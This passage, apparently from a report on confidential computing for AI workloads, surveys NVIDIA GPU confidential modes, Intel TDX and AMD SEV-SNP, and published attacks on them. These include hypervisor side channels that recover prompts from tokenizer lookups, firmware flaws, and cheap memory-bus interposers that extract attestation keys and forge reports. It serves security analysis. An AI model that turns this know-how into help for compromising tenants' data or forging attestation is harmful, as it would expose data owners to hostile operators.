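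The encryption method, AES-GCM, also detects changes to the data. The sender computes a tag from the ciphertext and the key and attaches it to the message. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both sides also keep a counter that goes up with every message and is an input to the encryption. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the check fails because the receiver's counter has moved on.

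The H100 processes the records in unencrypted form and stores them that way in its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. According to NVIDIA, this memory is secure against everyday physical attack tools. Leaving the records unencrypted also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

The GPU normally returns measures of the model's error and, from time to time, the weights for a checkpoint, but not the batch itself. A copy engine encrypts these results and writes them to the bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts them inside the CVM. CPU hardware does not encrypt files on their way to a disk, so Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that users of Intel's CVMs must protect the file system themselves, for example with full-disk encryption. Without that protection, the operator could read the weights a ministry saves.

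| Where the data are | Form | What the host's software can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Ciphertext under the tenant's key | Size and timing |
| CPU memory modules | Ciphertext under the CVM's key | No content |
| Inside the CPU chip | Readable | No content; the hardware blocks access |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Ciphertext under a session key | Size, timing and some control information |
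| H100 memory | Readable | No content; the firewall blocks access |

### How Hopper and Blackwell differ

For jobs that need more than one GPU, Hopper has a Protected PCIe mode, in which the operator assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single CVM. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's release announcement. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but the GPUs send each other unencrypted data over NVLink.

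In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic. The reply confirmed that it could and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", but gave reasons why such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker might struggle to find equipment that decodes it. They would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment, which might slow or corrupt the traffic enough for the tenant to notice. These obstacles may stop a dishonest technician, but they are less likely to stop a state that can build its own equipment.

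Another tenant has less opportunity to eavesdrop, because the mode leaves no GPU in the server for anyone else. Hopper's single-GPU mode allows more sharing, since the August 2025 release introduced support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Different tenants can then share the server's CPUs and main memory but not a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential mode does not work with MIG, which would split a GPU between tenants.

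Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but NVIDIA's documents conflict on when customers could use it. In the 14 August 2025 version of their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that gives up to eight Blackwell GPUs to one CVM and encrypts the links between them. In its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allows only one GPU per CVM on Blackwell and calls the limit temporary.

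The forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* largely explains the contradiction. A user set up a CVM with eight GPUs, but NVLink did not appear. The user was told that support for the B200, a Blackwell GPU for data centres, would come in a later release, and later reported eight-GPU systems working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. The August release had used version 580. The white paper therefore described the hardware's capabilities, some of which the software did not yet support when the release notes were written. NVIDIA's later post lists encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the newer B300.

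It is less clear whether the B200 encrypts its GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a close relative, adds memory encryption, but they tested only an H100 because no cloud company then offered the B100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA states in its release notes that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The B200 entry is worded almost identically but lacks that statement. The simplest explanation is that NVIDIA encrypts memory outside the package, where a probe could reach the wires, and leaves memory inside the package unencrypted, as on the H100. A tenant should probably assume that data in a B200's memory are readable until NVIDIA clearly says otherwise.

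The white paper also describes hardware encryption of PCIe traffic to the CPU before the software supported it. This method removes the need for bounce buffers. The paper first presents it as an available alternative on Blackwell, but later as something for "the future". The IBM and Ohio State researchers checked the notes for driver 590 and found that both GPU generations still relied on bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for the new method in February 2026, with more support to follow.

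AES-GCM encryption becomes unsafe if a key is ever used twice with the same counter value, so a system that sends enough data must eventually replace its keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically, but the release notes list no support for it in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or Blackwell's single-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, an application that uses up its counter values crashes. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. The suggested remedy, shutting down the CVM and starting a new one, would interrupt a training run of several weeks, though the run could resume from a checkpoint.

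| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind the firewall | Encryption unconfirmed |
| GPUs in one CVM | One, or all eight in a server | One, or up to eight since driver 590 |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| CPU to GPU | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers as of driver 590; direct encryption planned |

For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA advertises a single protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs.

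### What outside researchers found in the H100

Most of this account comes from NVIDIA, which has published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 MLSys conference paper, is therefore valuable as an outside look at how the H100 behaves.

The IBM and Ohio State researchers could not see inside the GPU's closed firmware, so they watched the traffic around it. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver. The closed parts call an encryption library, which the researchers replaced with a modified copy that showed when the software used each key. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and public descriptions. Their server had two AMD CPUs and eight H100s, but its software could attach only one GPU to a CVM, so they did not test the multi-GPU mode.

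To test the firewall, they wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the locations, or roughly 333,000, returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. Almost all the rest returned zero, and 0.19% returned an error.

The firewall hides most of what the host could see before, but the scan cannot show whether the remaining 1,042 locations are dangerous. The operator needs some of them to manage the card. NVIDIA does not document what each one does, and the researchers asked the company to explain them. A zero can mean either that the firewall hid a register or that no register exists there. The program only read the locations, so it did not test which of them a host could change.

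The researchers then traced the data passing between the CVM and the GPU and identified six paths. NVIDIA had to adapt each path from older software that trusted the host, and some are better protected than others.

| Path | What it carries | What remained exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | Requests from the driver to the GPU System Processor, and its replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
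| Control transfers | Data the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory through that processor | Timing that depends on size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the transfers |
| Memory clearing | Orders to wipe memory that a program has freed | The orders themselves and the signals that report completion |
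| CUDA | The tenant's data, model weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The control commands have the most serious weakness. The driver encrypts each command, but the information that organises the queue stays unencrypted in shared memory, which the researchers confirmed by reading that memory from the hypervisor. A host can see when commands arrive and, in some cases, infer their type with high accuracy from their length. It could also alter the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. This would damage the job's integrity even though the attacker could not write a valid command. The study describes this attack as possible, but the researchers did not carry it out.

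The timing leak is smaller. The researchers recorded 4,394 control transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but sizes within the smaller range were hard to tell apart. The host could therefore learn roughly how large some transfers were, which is far less than reading a batch of records. The researchers rated the exposed fault pointer as low risk because faults are rare.

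On the unified-memory and memory-clearing paths, SEC2 checks a signature on each command, so it should not run false commands even if a host redirects it to them. But SEC2 cannot encrypt, only decrypt, so its completion signals are unprotected, and a host could in principle forge the signal that a piece of memory is clean. This probably matters less between tenants than within a job, because the GPU's firmware also clears the whole memory when a tenant leaves.

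The training data and weights pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, so this is the path a tenant cares about most. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the right kinds of keys and call the encryption library, but they call the rest of their account of this path "reasoned speculation".

NVIDIA's public statements are somewhat too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, and NVIDIA's H100 post extends this to commands and synchronisation signals. The study found some of both unencrypted. It did not find readable training data or weights in shared memory, which supports NVIDIA's central claim but does not prove it for the closed path. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too and making the timing less revealing.

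### What the guarantee leaves out

NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. Cutting the power stops the job but should not reveal its data, because the hypervisor cannot read the session keys and a reset destroys them.

The line between basic and sophisticated physical attacks is less clear. NVIDIA aims to protect against interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record its traffic, on both PCIe and main memory, but not against someone opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside. According to Asad and colleagues, however, AMD's threat model excludes interposers on the memory bus. The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, so a tenant on an AMD server who relies on NVIDIA's broader promise would be relying on a guarantee that AMD does not make. As Asad and colleagues point out, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns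 the building. AMD's design therefore treats that company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it controls physical access to the server.

AMD also excludes side channels in the CPU, such as the timing of a CVM's operations, and bugs in the tenant's own software.

Closed firmware limits how much of the remaining guarantee outsiders can check. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but not the firmware or the main CUDA software. The IBM and Ohio State researchers could not establish which of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation report. A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference identified one processor, while the company's patents identify another. The researchers argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the protected boundary. But if skilled researchers with access to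 the hardware have to infer such a basic fact, they would have little chance of finding a subtle flaw in the same firmware. Their description of the system may also soon be out of date, since the driver's code suggests that Blackwell can start its processors in a different order.

No comparable outside study supports Blackwell's NVLink encryption. The user on NVIDIA's forum confirmed that the feature runs but did not test whether it withstands an attacker.

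Attestation cannot make up for this, because it only compares the firmware's fingerprint with a list that NVIDIA wrote. A tenant can confirm that the GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware, but must trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

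## Code reviews and software attacks by the machine's operator

Outsiders can check little of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, but they have studied the CPU's protections much more closely. Those protections matter for the GPU too, since an operator who can read the CVM's memory gets the tenant's records, session keys and finished weights without attacking the GPU. An operator who can only change what the CVM does might still make it accept a GPU that failed attestation.

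The evidence comes from code reviews that Google and Microsoft did with Intel, and from experiments in which researchers acted as a hostile operator.

### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Intel's TDX relies on software called the TDX module. Intel signs it, the CPU runs it in a protected area, and the hypervisor has to go through it to create, schedule or move a CVM. A bug in the module can therefore expose the CVMs on a server even if the encryption is sound. Intel publishes the module's source code, so outsiders can look for such bugs.

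Working with Intel's engineers, Google's researchers reviewed unfinished code for TDX 1.0 and confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, all of which Intel fixed before the final products came out, according to Google Project Zero. They also identified five areas where later versions could add more layers of defence. They had no machine that could run TDX, so they could not test their ideas on real hardware. Google (2023) also examined side channels, including ways for a hypervisor to learn which parts of its memory a CVM is using.

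Version 1.5 gave reviewers much more to check. One of its main new features is live migration, which lets an operator move a running CVM to another server, for instance to repair the first one. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes the two companies' four-month review of this version, which ended with two weeks of joint work on site. The reviewers read the code and design documents by hand and tested their suspicions with an emulator that Microsoft wrote to run the TDX module on an ordinary computer. They examined 29 attack vectors, confirmed six vulnerabilities and made 15 recommendations for extra safeguards.

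Three of the six broke TDX's central guarantee of confidentiality and integrity, through forged attestation data or a complete takeover of the TDX module. One of the forgeries exploited a circular dependency in the design. Each migration uses a helper CVM at either end, and the two helpers agree on the keys that encrypt the transfer. A tenant could trust a helper only if the attestation data were sound, but during migration only the helper protected those data. A hostile operator with its own helper could therefore give a malicious CVM the fingerprints of a tenant's genuine one. The tenant's key service would then accept the report and release its secrets. Tenants who had forbidden migration were also vulnerable.

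Hania and colleagues also describe a version of this attack that another customer of the same cloud could carry out, without a hostile operator, after compromising a computer on the path of the migration traffic. The flaw in the defence against operators therefore also weakened the separation between tenants. Intel fixed the problem in version 1.5.05 by making the report identify the helper on the destination server, whatever the transferred data contained.

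Google reviewed the code again in the second and third quarters of 2025, this time with a server that could run it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.5 had 34,862 more lines than version 1.0. The team concentrated on the new features and built a toolkit for live experiments. Two established programs for automatic code analysis found little. Because language models had improved so much since the first review, the team also used Google's Gemini to analyse the code and NotebookLM to search Intel's long specifications.

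The researchers found five vulnerabilities. The worst scored 7.9 on the industry's ten-point severity scale and let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine (CVM). During a migration, the hypervisor could switch the arriving CVM into debug mode, a developer setting that opens its memory to the host. The researchers demonstrated this on a single server that acted as both source and destination, so a hostile operator would not need a second machine. The flaw affected only CVMs that permitted migration. The other four vulnerabilities scored between 4.1 and 4.4 and leaked memory belonging to the TDX module, which could help an attacker prepare a more serious attack. The team also reported several weaknesses that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

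Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. Neither Microsoft nor Google's second team reviewed MCHECK, closed Intel firmware that checks whether a server's configuration is safe. Google's team could not get MCHECK's source code, and Hania and colleagues note that every component they reviewed depends on the firmware. Google's second review also excluded attacks that reveal a CVM's pattern of memory use.

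### Reading a chatbot's prompts on Intel servers

In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published an attack of this kind in *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access and no help from inside the CVM. Because the host shares the CPU's caches with the CVM and manages its memory, the attacker can observe which small blocks of memory the CVM uses, and in what order, without decrypting that memory.

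Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into fragments and looks up a number for each one in a large table. Different fragments lead to different parts of the table. Popular open models have public vocabularies, and a company that adapts such a model usually keeps its vocabulary. An attacker who sees which entries the tokenizer looks up can therefore work out what the user wrote in a prompt.

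The researchers tested this with 500 one-sentence questions and two small open models, and the CVM processed each question only once. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original, and 287 questions were recovered perfectly. With Google's Gemma 3, the average similarity was 94.2%, and 316 questions were recovered perfectly. In a second test, the researchers put invented personal details into the prompts and recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

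Both models ran entirely on the CPU. Tokenizers usually run there even when a GPU does the rest of the work, and Hornetz and colleagues conclude that "GPU confidentiality offers no protection" against this leak. A ministry that ran a chatbot on confidential H100s might therefore expose its officials' questions even if the model's weights stayed secret.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The CVM had a single virtual processor and did little else, whereas a busy service handles many requests at once, which might make the traces harder to read. The attacker also needed about six hours of preparation, during which it sent its own prompts to the service to find where the table was in memory. This is feasible against a public chatbot, but a training job that accepts no outside input would be harder to attack this way.

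The attack worked on all three generations of Xeon server CPUs that the team tested: Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. In a brief reply, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can mitigate such attacks with software inside the TEE if they follow its guidance. TDX's threat model leaves side channels of this type to the developer. The researchers built a safer table in which every lookup looks the same from outside. Its lookups took about 53 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds, a small delay compared with the time a model needs to answer.

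Intel's reply is therefore reasonable for tokenizers. It is less satisfactory for tenants who move existing software into a CVM and expect the hardware to protect it, because they would have to find and rewrite every other program whose memory use depends on a secret. According to Hornetz and colleagues, a complete solution requires hardware changes.

### Three attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP

Side channels leave the CVM's memory encrypted and its programs intact. Several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP went further.

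The StackWarp attack, published in January 2026, lets a hypervisor alter the stack pointer inside a CVM, the value that tells a running program where to find its working data. Changing it can divert the program or corrupt the data. The attacker has to run code on the same CPU core as the CVM, which is possible when hyperthreading lets one core handle two streams of work. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports that its researchers recovered a private encryption key, logged in without the correct password and ran their own code with the CVM's highest privileges. In their paper, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) describe the result as "fully breaking integrity".

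AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips. CISPA also names Zen 1 and Zen 2, probably because they contain the same undocumented setting, but the server versions of those chips predate SEV-SNP. CISPA advises operators to install the updates and consider turning off hyperthreading for CVMs whose integrity matters most.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) interfered with the links inside the CPU while AMD's security processor was setting up the table that controls access to memory. They could then read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation report. The attack requires control of both the server's start-up firmware and the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is meant to withstand because it assumes that both may be hostile. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to some Zen 5 products,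 though AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. A second attack from ETH Zurich, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), used the same internal links to trick the security processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.

AMD's severity scores make the two flaws look milder than the experiments do. AMD scored StackWarp at 3.2 (low) and Fabricked at 5.9 (medium), and recorded no loss of confidentiality for either. Yet the StackWarp team recovered a private key, and the Fabricked team gained access to a CVM's memory. Google Cloud describes the Fabricked flaw as a threat to both confidentiality and integrity. A tenant who ranks updates by AMD's scores could therefore leave the fix for a serious flaw until last.

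The attack published in May 2026 is harder to repair. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which a third-generation EPYC chip, codenamed Milan, derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. They needed administrator control of the host and a way to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. They replaced it through the server's management controller, without needing to open the machine.

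AMD designed these keys to stop an operator from passing off old firmware as new. The chip runs its root secret through a one-way function repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Anyone with the key for one version can therefore calculate the keys for older versions but not newer ones. An attacker who takes over a chip running old firmware should get only an old key, and reports signed with it would show that the chip lacks the latest patches.

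This design had limited the damage from an earlier flaw in Milan, which AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in code built permanently into the chip, so AMD could not remove it, and an operator can still reinstall the old firmware that exposes it. AMD instead gave the repaired firmware a higher version number, so that an attacker running the old version would get only the old version's key. Shen and Qin used the 2021 flaw to get inside the security processor, then found a second weakness there that exposed the root secret. With that secret, an operator can sign a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released.

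AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. Shen and Qin also include AMD's response to the second step, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because it depends on the first. That answer is inadequate because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect tenants from an operator who may not keep modern firmware installed, and here the operator can bring the old firmware back. The full attack applies to Milan but not to Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, which have an extra check that blocks the first step.

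### How a cloud company patches its fleet

On 11 August 2026, Google announced another set of flaws in Intel's TDX firmware, which affected all of its CVMs that use TDX. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, a hostile host could have bypassed attestation checks, reached restricted registers or decrypted a CVM's memory. Google rated the problem as high severity and said in the same bulletin that it had already upgraded its servers. Customers needed to act only if they had received a separate notice.

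Google had handled the five flaws from its own review in the same way. Intel released fixes between September and December 2025, and the public learned of the flaws on 10 February 2026, when Google reported that its whole fleet had the updates. Large cloud companies can therefore protect thousands of tenants before most attackers know what to look for. A small computing centre that waits for its server supplier to package an update would probably take longer.

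However, the patch comes from Google, and confidential computing is meant to protect tenants without requiring them to trust the operator. If Google is honest, its upgrades protect tenants from a rogue administrator or an intruder. A tenant that distrusts the operator as an organisation, perhaps because a government can compel it to cooperate, needs to check the bulletin's claims before relying on them.

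### Maturing scrutiny or an unreliable base?

The three TDX reviews found 10, six and five vulnerabilities. The teams examined different code with different tools, and the 10 vulnerabilities from 2023 never reached a finished product, so the decline doesn't reliably show progress.

There is reason for optimism, because the record so far fits a young technology whose makers are finding and fixing its flaws. Intel gives rival cloud companies its source code and its engineers' time, and reviewers can now use an emulator, real hardware and language models. Exploiting the most serious flaw of 2025 required a feature that tenants can refuse. AMD's newer chips also block the method that gave access to the security processor on its Milan chips.

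The later flaws are no less serious than the early ones, however, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Microsoft's team found missing checks in TDX's migration code, and a year later Google found a full compromise in the same part of the product. The August 2026 flaws again included a way to decrypt memory. Some known weaknesses also stayed open. In 2023 Google described ways a hypervisor might track a CVM's memory use, and three years later Hornetz and colleagues turned one of them into a working attack. Intel still gives tenants no way to switch off the function involved, even if they never need it.

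Repairs have also failed. After researchers learned to pause a CVM after each instruction, which makes side channels much easier to read, Intel added a defence that stopped every known version of the technique. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) got round it with an accuracy above 99.99%, higher than without the defence, which suggests that the design is not yet mature. The method is slow enough for a tenant to notice, and Intel plans a fix.

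The pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth for now, at least for a tenant whose enemy is a capable state. In mid-2025, a server with the newest TDX module still had a flaw that could be used to compromise any CVM that permitted migration. The tenant could not have known about the flaw, and a state that found it first would have had little reason to report it. The same protection is worth much more against an ordinary dishonest administrator, who would have to discover such a flaw or use a published one before the patch arrives.

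None of this makes CPUs look worse than GPUs. NVIDIA's firmware has a shorter list of published flaws partly because outsiders cannot read it.

### What a tenant can check

A CVM's attestation report includes security version numbers for the firmware beneath it. The tenant can set a minimum for each and withhold its keys from any machine below those minimums. After an AMD flaw in early 2025, for example, Google Cloud published minimums of 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the CPU's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD also told customers that a CVM could confirm the fix through its report. The August 2026 bulletin gives no such numbers and refers readers to six Intel advisories.

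| Flaw | When operators could get a fix | Public disclosure | What the tenant can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five TDX flaws from Google's second review | September to December 2025 | February 2026 | TDX module 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 or later, depending on the processor |
| StackWarp | June to December 2025 | January 2026 | The microcode version AMD lists for the chip |
| Fabricked | November to December 2025 | April 2026 | SEV-SNP firmware 5 or later on Zen 5, 28 on Zen 4, 29 on Milan |
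| TDXRay | No firmware fix | April 2026 | Nothing; the tenant must change its own software |
| Milan root secret | First step mitigated in 2021; no fix for the second | May 2026 | No version number is reliable |

Some settings shown in a report matter as much as the version numbers, including whether a TDX machine is in debug mode and whether the operator may migrate it. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to keep migration disabled until the fix had reached every server. Even after that, a tenant that permits migration needs a policy that sets minimum versions for the destination. Otherwise the operator could start the CVM on a patched server, let it pass the check and then move it to an unpatched one.

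The check can also lag behind the patches. Operators had fixes for the five TDX flaws, StackWarp and Fabricked months before the public heard of them, and a tenant cannot demand a patch it does not know exists. Intel's TCB Recovery process makes attestation show when a machine's components are out of date. For the five flaws from Google's second review, Intel planned to begin that process only after the February disclosure. Until then, a tenant that relied on Intel's verdict probably could not have told a patched server from an unpatched one.

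The version check should still work against Fabricked, even though the attack can forge a report. AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version, so an unpatched Zen 5 machine should be unable to sign as a patched one. But an operator who has extracted a Milan chip's root secret can sign a report with whatever version the tenant demands. Updating the firmware afterwards does not prevent this, because the new version's key is derived from the same secret. Tenants who distrust their operator should probably refuse Milan servers altogether.

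## Attacks that need physical access to the server

The attack on AMD's Milan chips needed only software. In autumn 2025, researchers in the United States and Belgium showed that someone who can open a server can do comparable damage to much newer machines with cheap equipment, and that no software update can stop such attacks. In each experiment, they placed an interposer between the server's processor and memory to record or alter the traffic.

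### Three experiments on the memory bus

In the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already used memory traffic to work out which addresses a protected program was using. But earlier estimates put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could attempt one.

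WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, undercut that argument. It targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and let the researchers extract the key that a machine uses to sign its attestation reports. Extracting it took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a confidential blockchain, and received a secret that its members share.

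Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, used a device that cost less than 50 euros. WireTap only monitors memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM redirects some of it so that an attacker's requests reach protected data. According to SecurityWeek, it could read any SGX-protected memory and broke attestation on fully patched AMD servers. It also bypassed fixes that Intel and AMD introduced after an attack by the same group in 2024.

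Neither device worked on DDR5, the newer memory in current servers. Four weeks after WireTap, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to DDR5 in *TEE.fail*, again for under $1,000. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, so the attack affects the Intel servers that can run a GPU in confidential mode.

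The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, so a technician would need an administrator's rights or help. Published times for the attack range from three to 15 minutes, and presumably exclude the time needed to get into the building. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, which makes it a poor tool for copying a large model's weights. That limit is less of an obstacle to stealing a signing key, because the key is tiny.

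### Why the encryption leaks

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext unless the encryption key has changed. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer cannot read the answer but can see when it changes. An observer who learns what one ciphertext stands for can recognise it from then on.

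Cryptographic software is particularly exposed because it may fetch values from a small set in an order that depends on the secret key while signing a message. An attacker who sees which ciphertexts recur can then recover the key.

The usual remedy is to mix in a value that changes with every write. Intel's SGX for personal computers did this, but it could protect only a few hundred megabytes, and the server version had to handle up to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix soon. Intel told the TEE.fail team that microcode cannot change the encryption engine, so chips already in data centres will stay vulnerable.

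AMD's Zen 5 chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a CVM. The keys belonged to software in the CVM and did not include AMD's attestation key, so the result is narrower than the one against Intel.

### What a stolen attestation key can do

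Anyone with a copy of the key can sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no TEE. A tenant that accepts the report then sends its decryption keys to a machine the attacker can read.

TEE.fail extracted Intel attestation keys from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", its best rating. A tenant who required the latest patches would therefore still have accepted attestations forged with those keys.

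The same keys also defeated the check on NVIDIA GPUs, although the team extracted nothing from a GPU. The researchers combined a forged CPU report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The researchers explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that this worked because the CVM anchors trust in the GPU.

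An attacker may therefore not need physical access to the server that a ministry thinks it is renting. The attacker could buy one server, extract its key in private and use the key to make another computer pass as a protected machine. The ministry's job would still have to be sent to that computer, which is easy for the operator to arrange but hard for an outsider.

A forged report identifies the chip whose key signed it, so Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen. But a thief has every reason to hide the theft. The damage is also greater when many machines share a secret. In the Secret Network experiment, one compromised machine was enough to obtain the master key for the whole network. An AI cluster that gives every server the same key to decrypt a model's weights would have the same weakness.

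### Testing the chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both responded on the day the attack became public. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside its threat model. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation because such attacks are outside its threat model too. An Ars Technica article that Wombatech (2025) reproduced lists NVIDIA among the companies that exclude physical attacks, although NVIDIA has said it aims to stop interposers on main memory.

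Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion, arguing that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. The makers can answer that their technical documents never promised this. Memory encryption was meant to stop milder physical attacks, such as reading a module removed from a machine. Whether the exclusion matters to a tenant depends on who controls the building.

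The exclusion is mostly reasonable in a large company's data centre. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites, and notes that several people would know about an interposer attack there, any of whom might talk. This should be enough against another tenant or a foreign criminal, but it is less convincing against staff who are allowed to open servers. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research organisation that works for the government, includes a malicious insider at the cloud company among the adversaries. The Battering RAM paper also names rogue employees and data centre technicians as plausible attackers.

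A state-run laboratory may guard its machines as well as a commercial operator does, but its guards answer to the state. This hardly matters to a ministry that trains a model on its own country's records. It matters more to a company that brings its weights to the laboratory, because the isolation guarantees exclude physical attacks and so don't protect the company from the state, which controls access to the machines. A commercial operator that attacked its tenants would risk future revenue. A state-run laboratory has less revenue to lose, though a government that wants industrial partners still has some reason not to attack them. If a supplier maintains the machines, its technicians also need physical access.

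The exclusion leaves a tenant with almost no protection at a site that a hostile state can reach. The state can seize servers, or compel the operator to cooperate and keep silent. The Ritual essay argues that legal pressure would be quieter than a physical attack and that the customer might never find out. Its main example is the American national security letter, a secret demand for records, which is a much weaker power than an order to tamper with a server. The essay also speculates that a state could force a chip maker to hand over the root keys of its processors.

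If operators in different countries run the same job, a mismatch in their results can expose tampering. But each additional operator that holds the weights also increases the risk of a leak.

### Proof of Cloud

Attestation shows which code is running but not where the machine is. A report from a guarded data centre can look the same as one from an attacker's garage. Proof of Cloud is a family of schemes that add a signed statement about the machine's location or owner. Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs services in TEEs, presents them in *Mind the Gap* as a way to identify the data centre owner whom tenants already have to trust.

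*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs fingerprints of a server's start-up software. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. Each CVM includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key in its attestation report, and the tenant checks that this report and the TPM's signed report are fresh and match. An attacker who runs the CVM at home and forwards attestation requests to a TPM in a real data centre should fail this check. The team built a prototype on Google Cloud and formally proved that the two reports must come from one machine.

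The proof assumes that an attacker cannot forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made forgery possible. So a tenant should probably also compare the chip's identity number with a list from the data centre's owner. Sakurai argues that this comparison works even against a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. A key taken from a server outside the data centre would point to a chip that is not on the list.

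Several schemes now use such numbers or something similar.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD | Meant for cloud companies only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Part of Intel's attestation software |
| Proof of Cloud paper | The cloud company, through the TPM | Intel | Prototype |
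| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Intel and AMD | Early; human witnesses only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype; emulated hardware for Arm |

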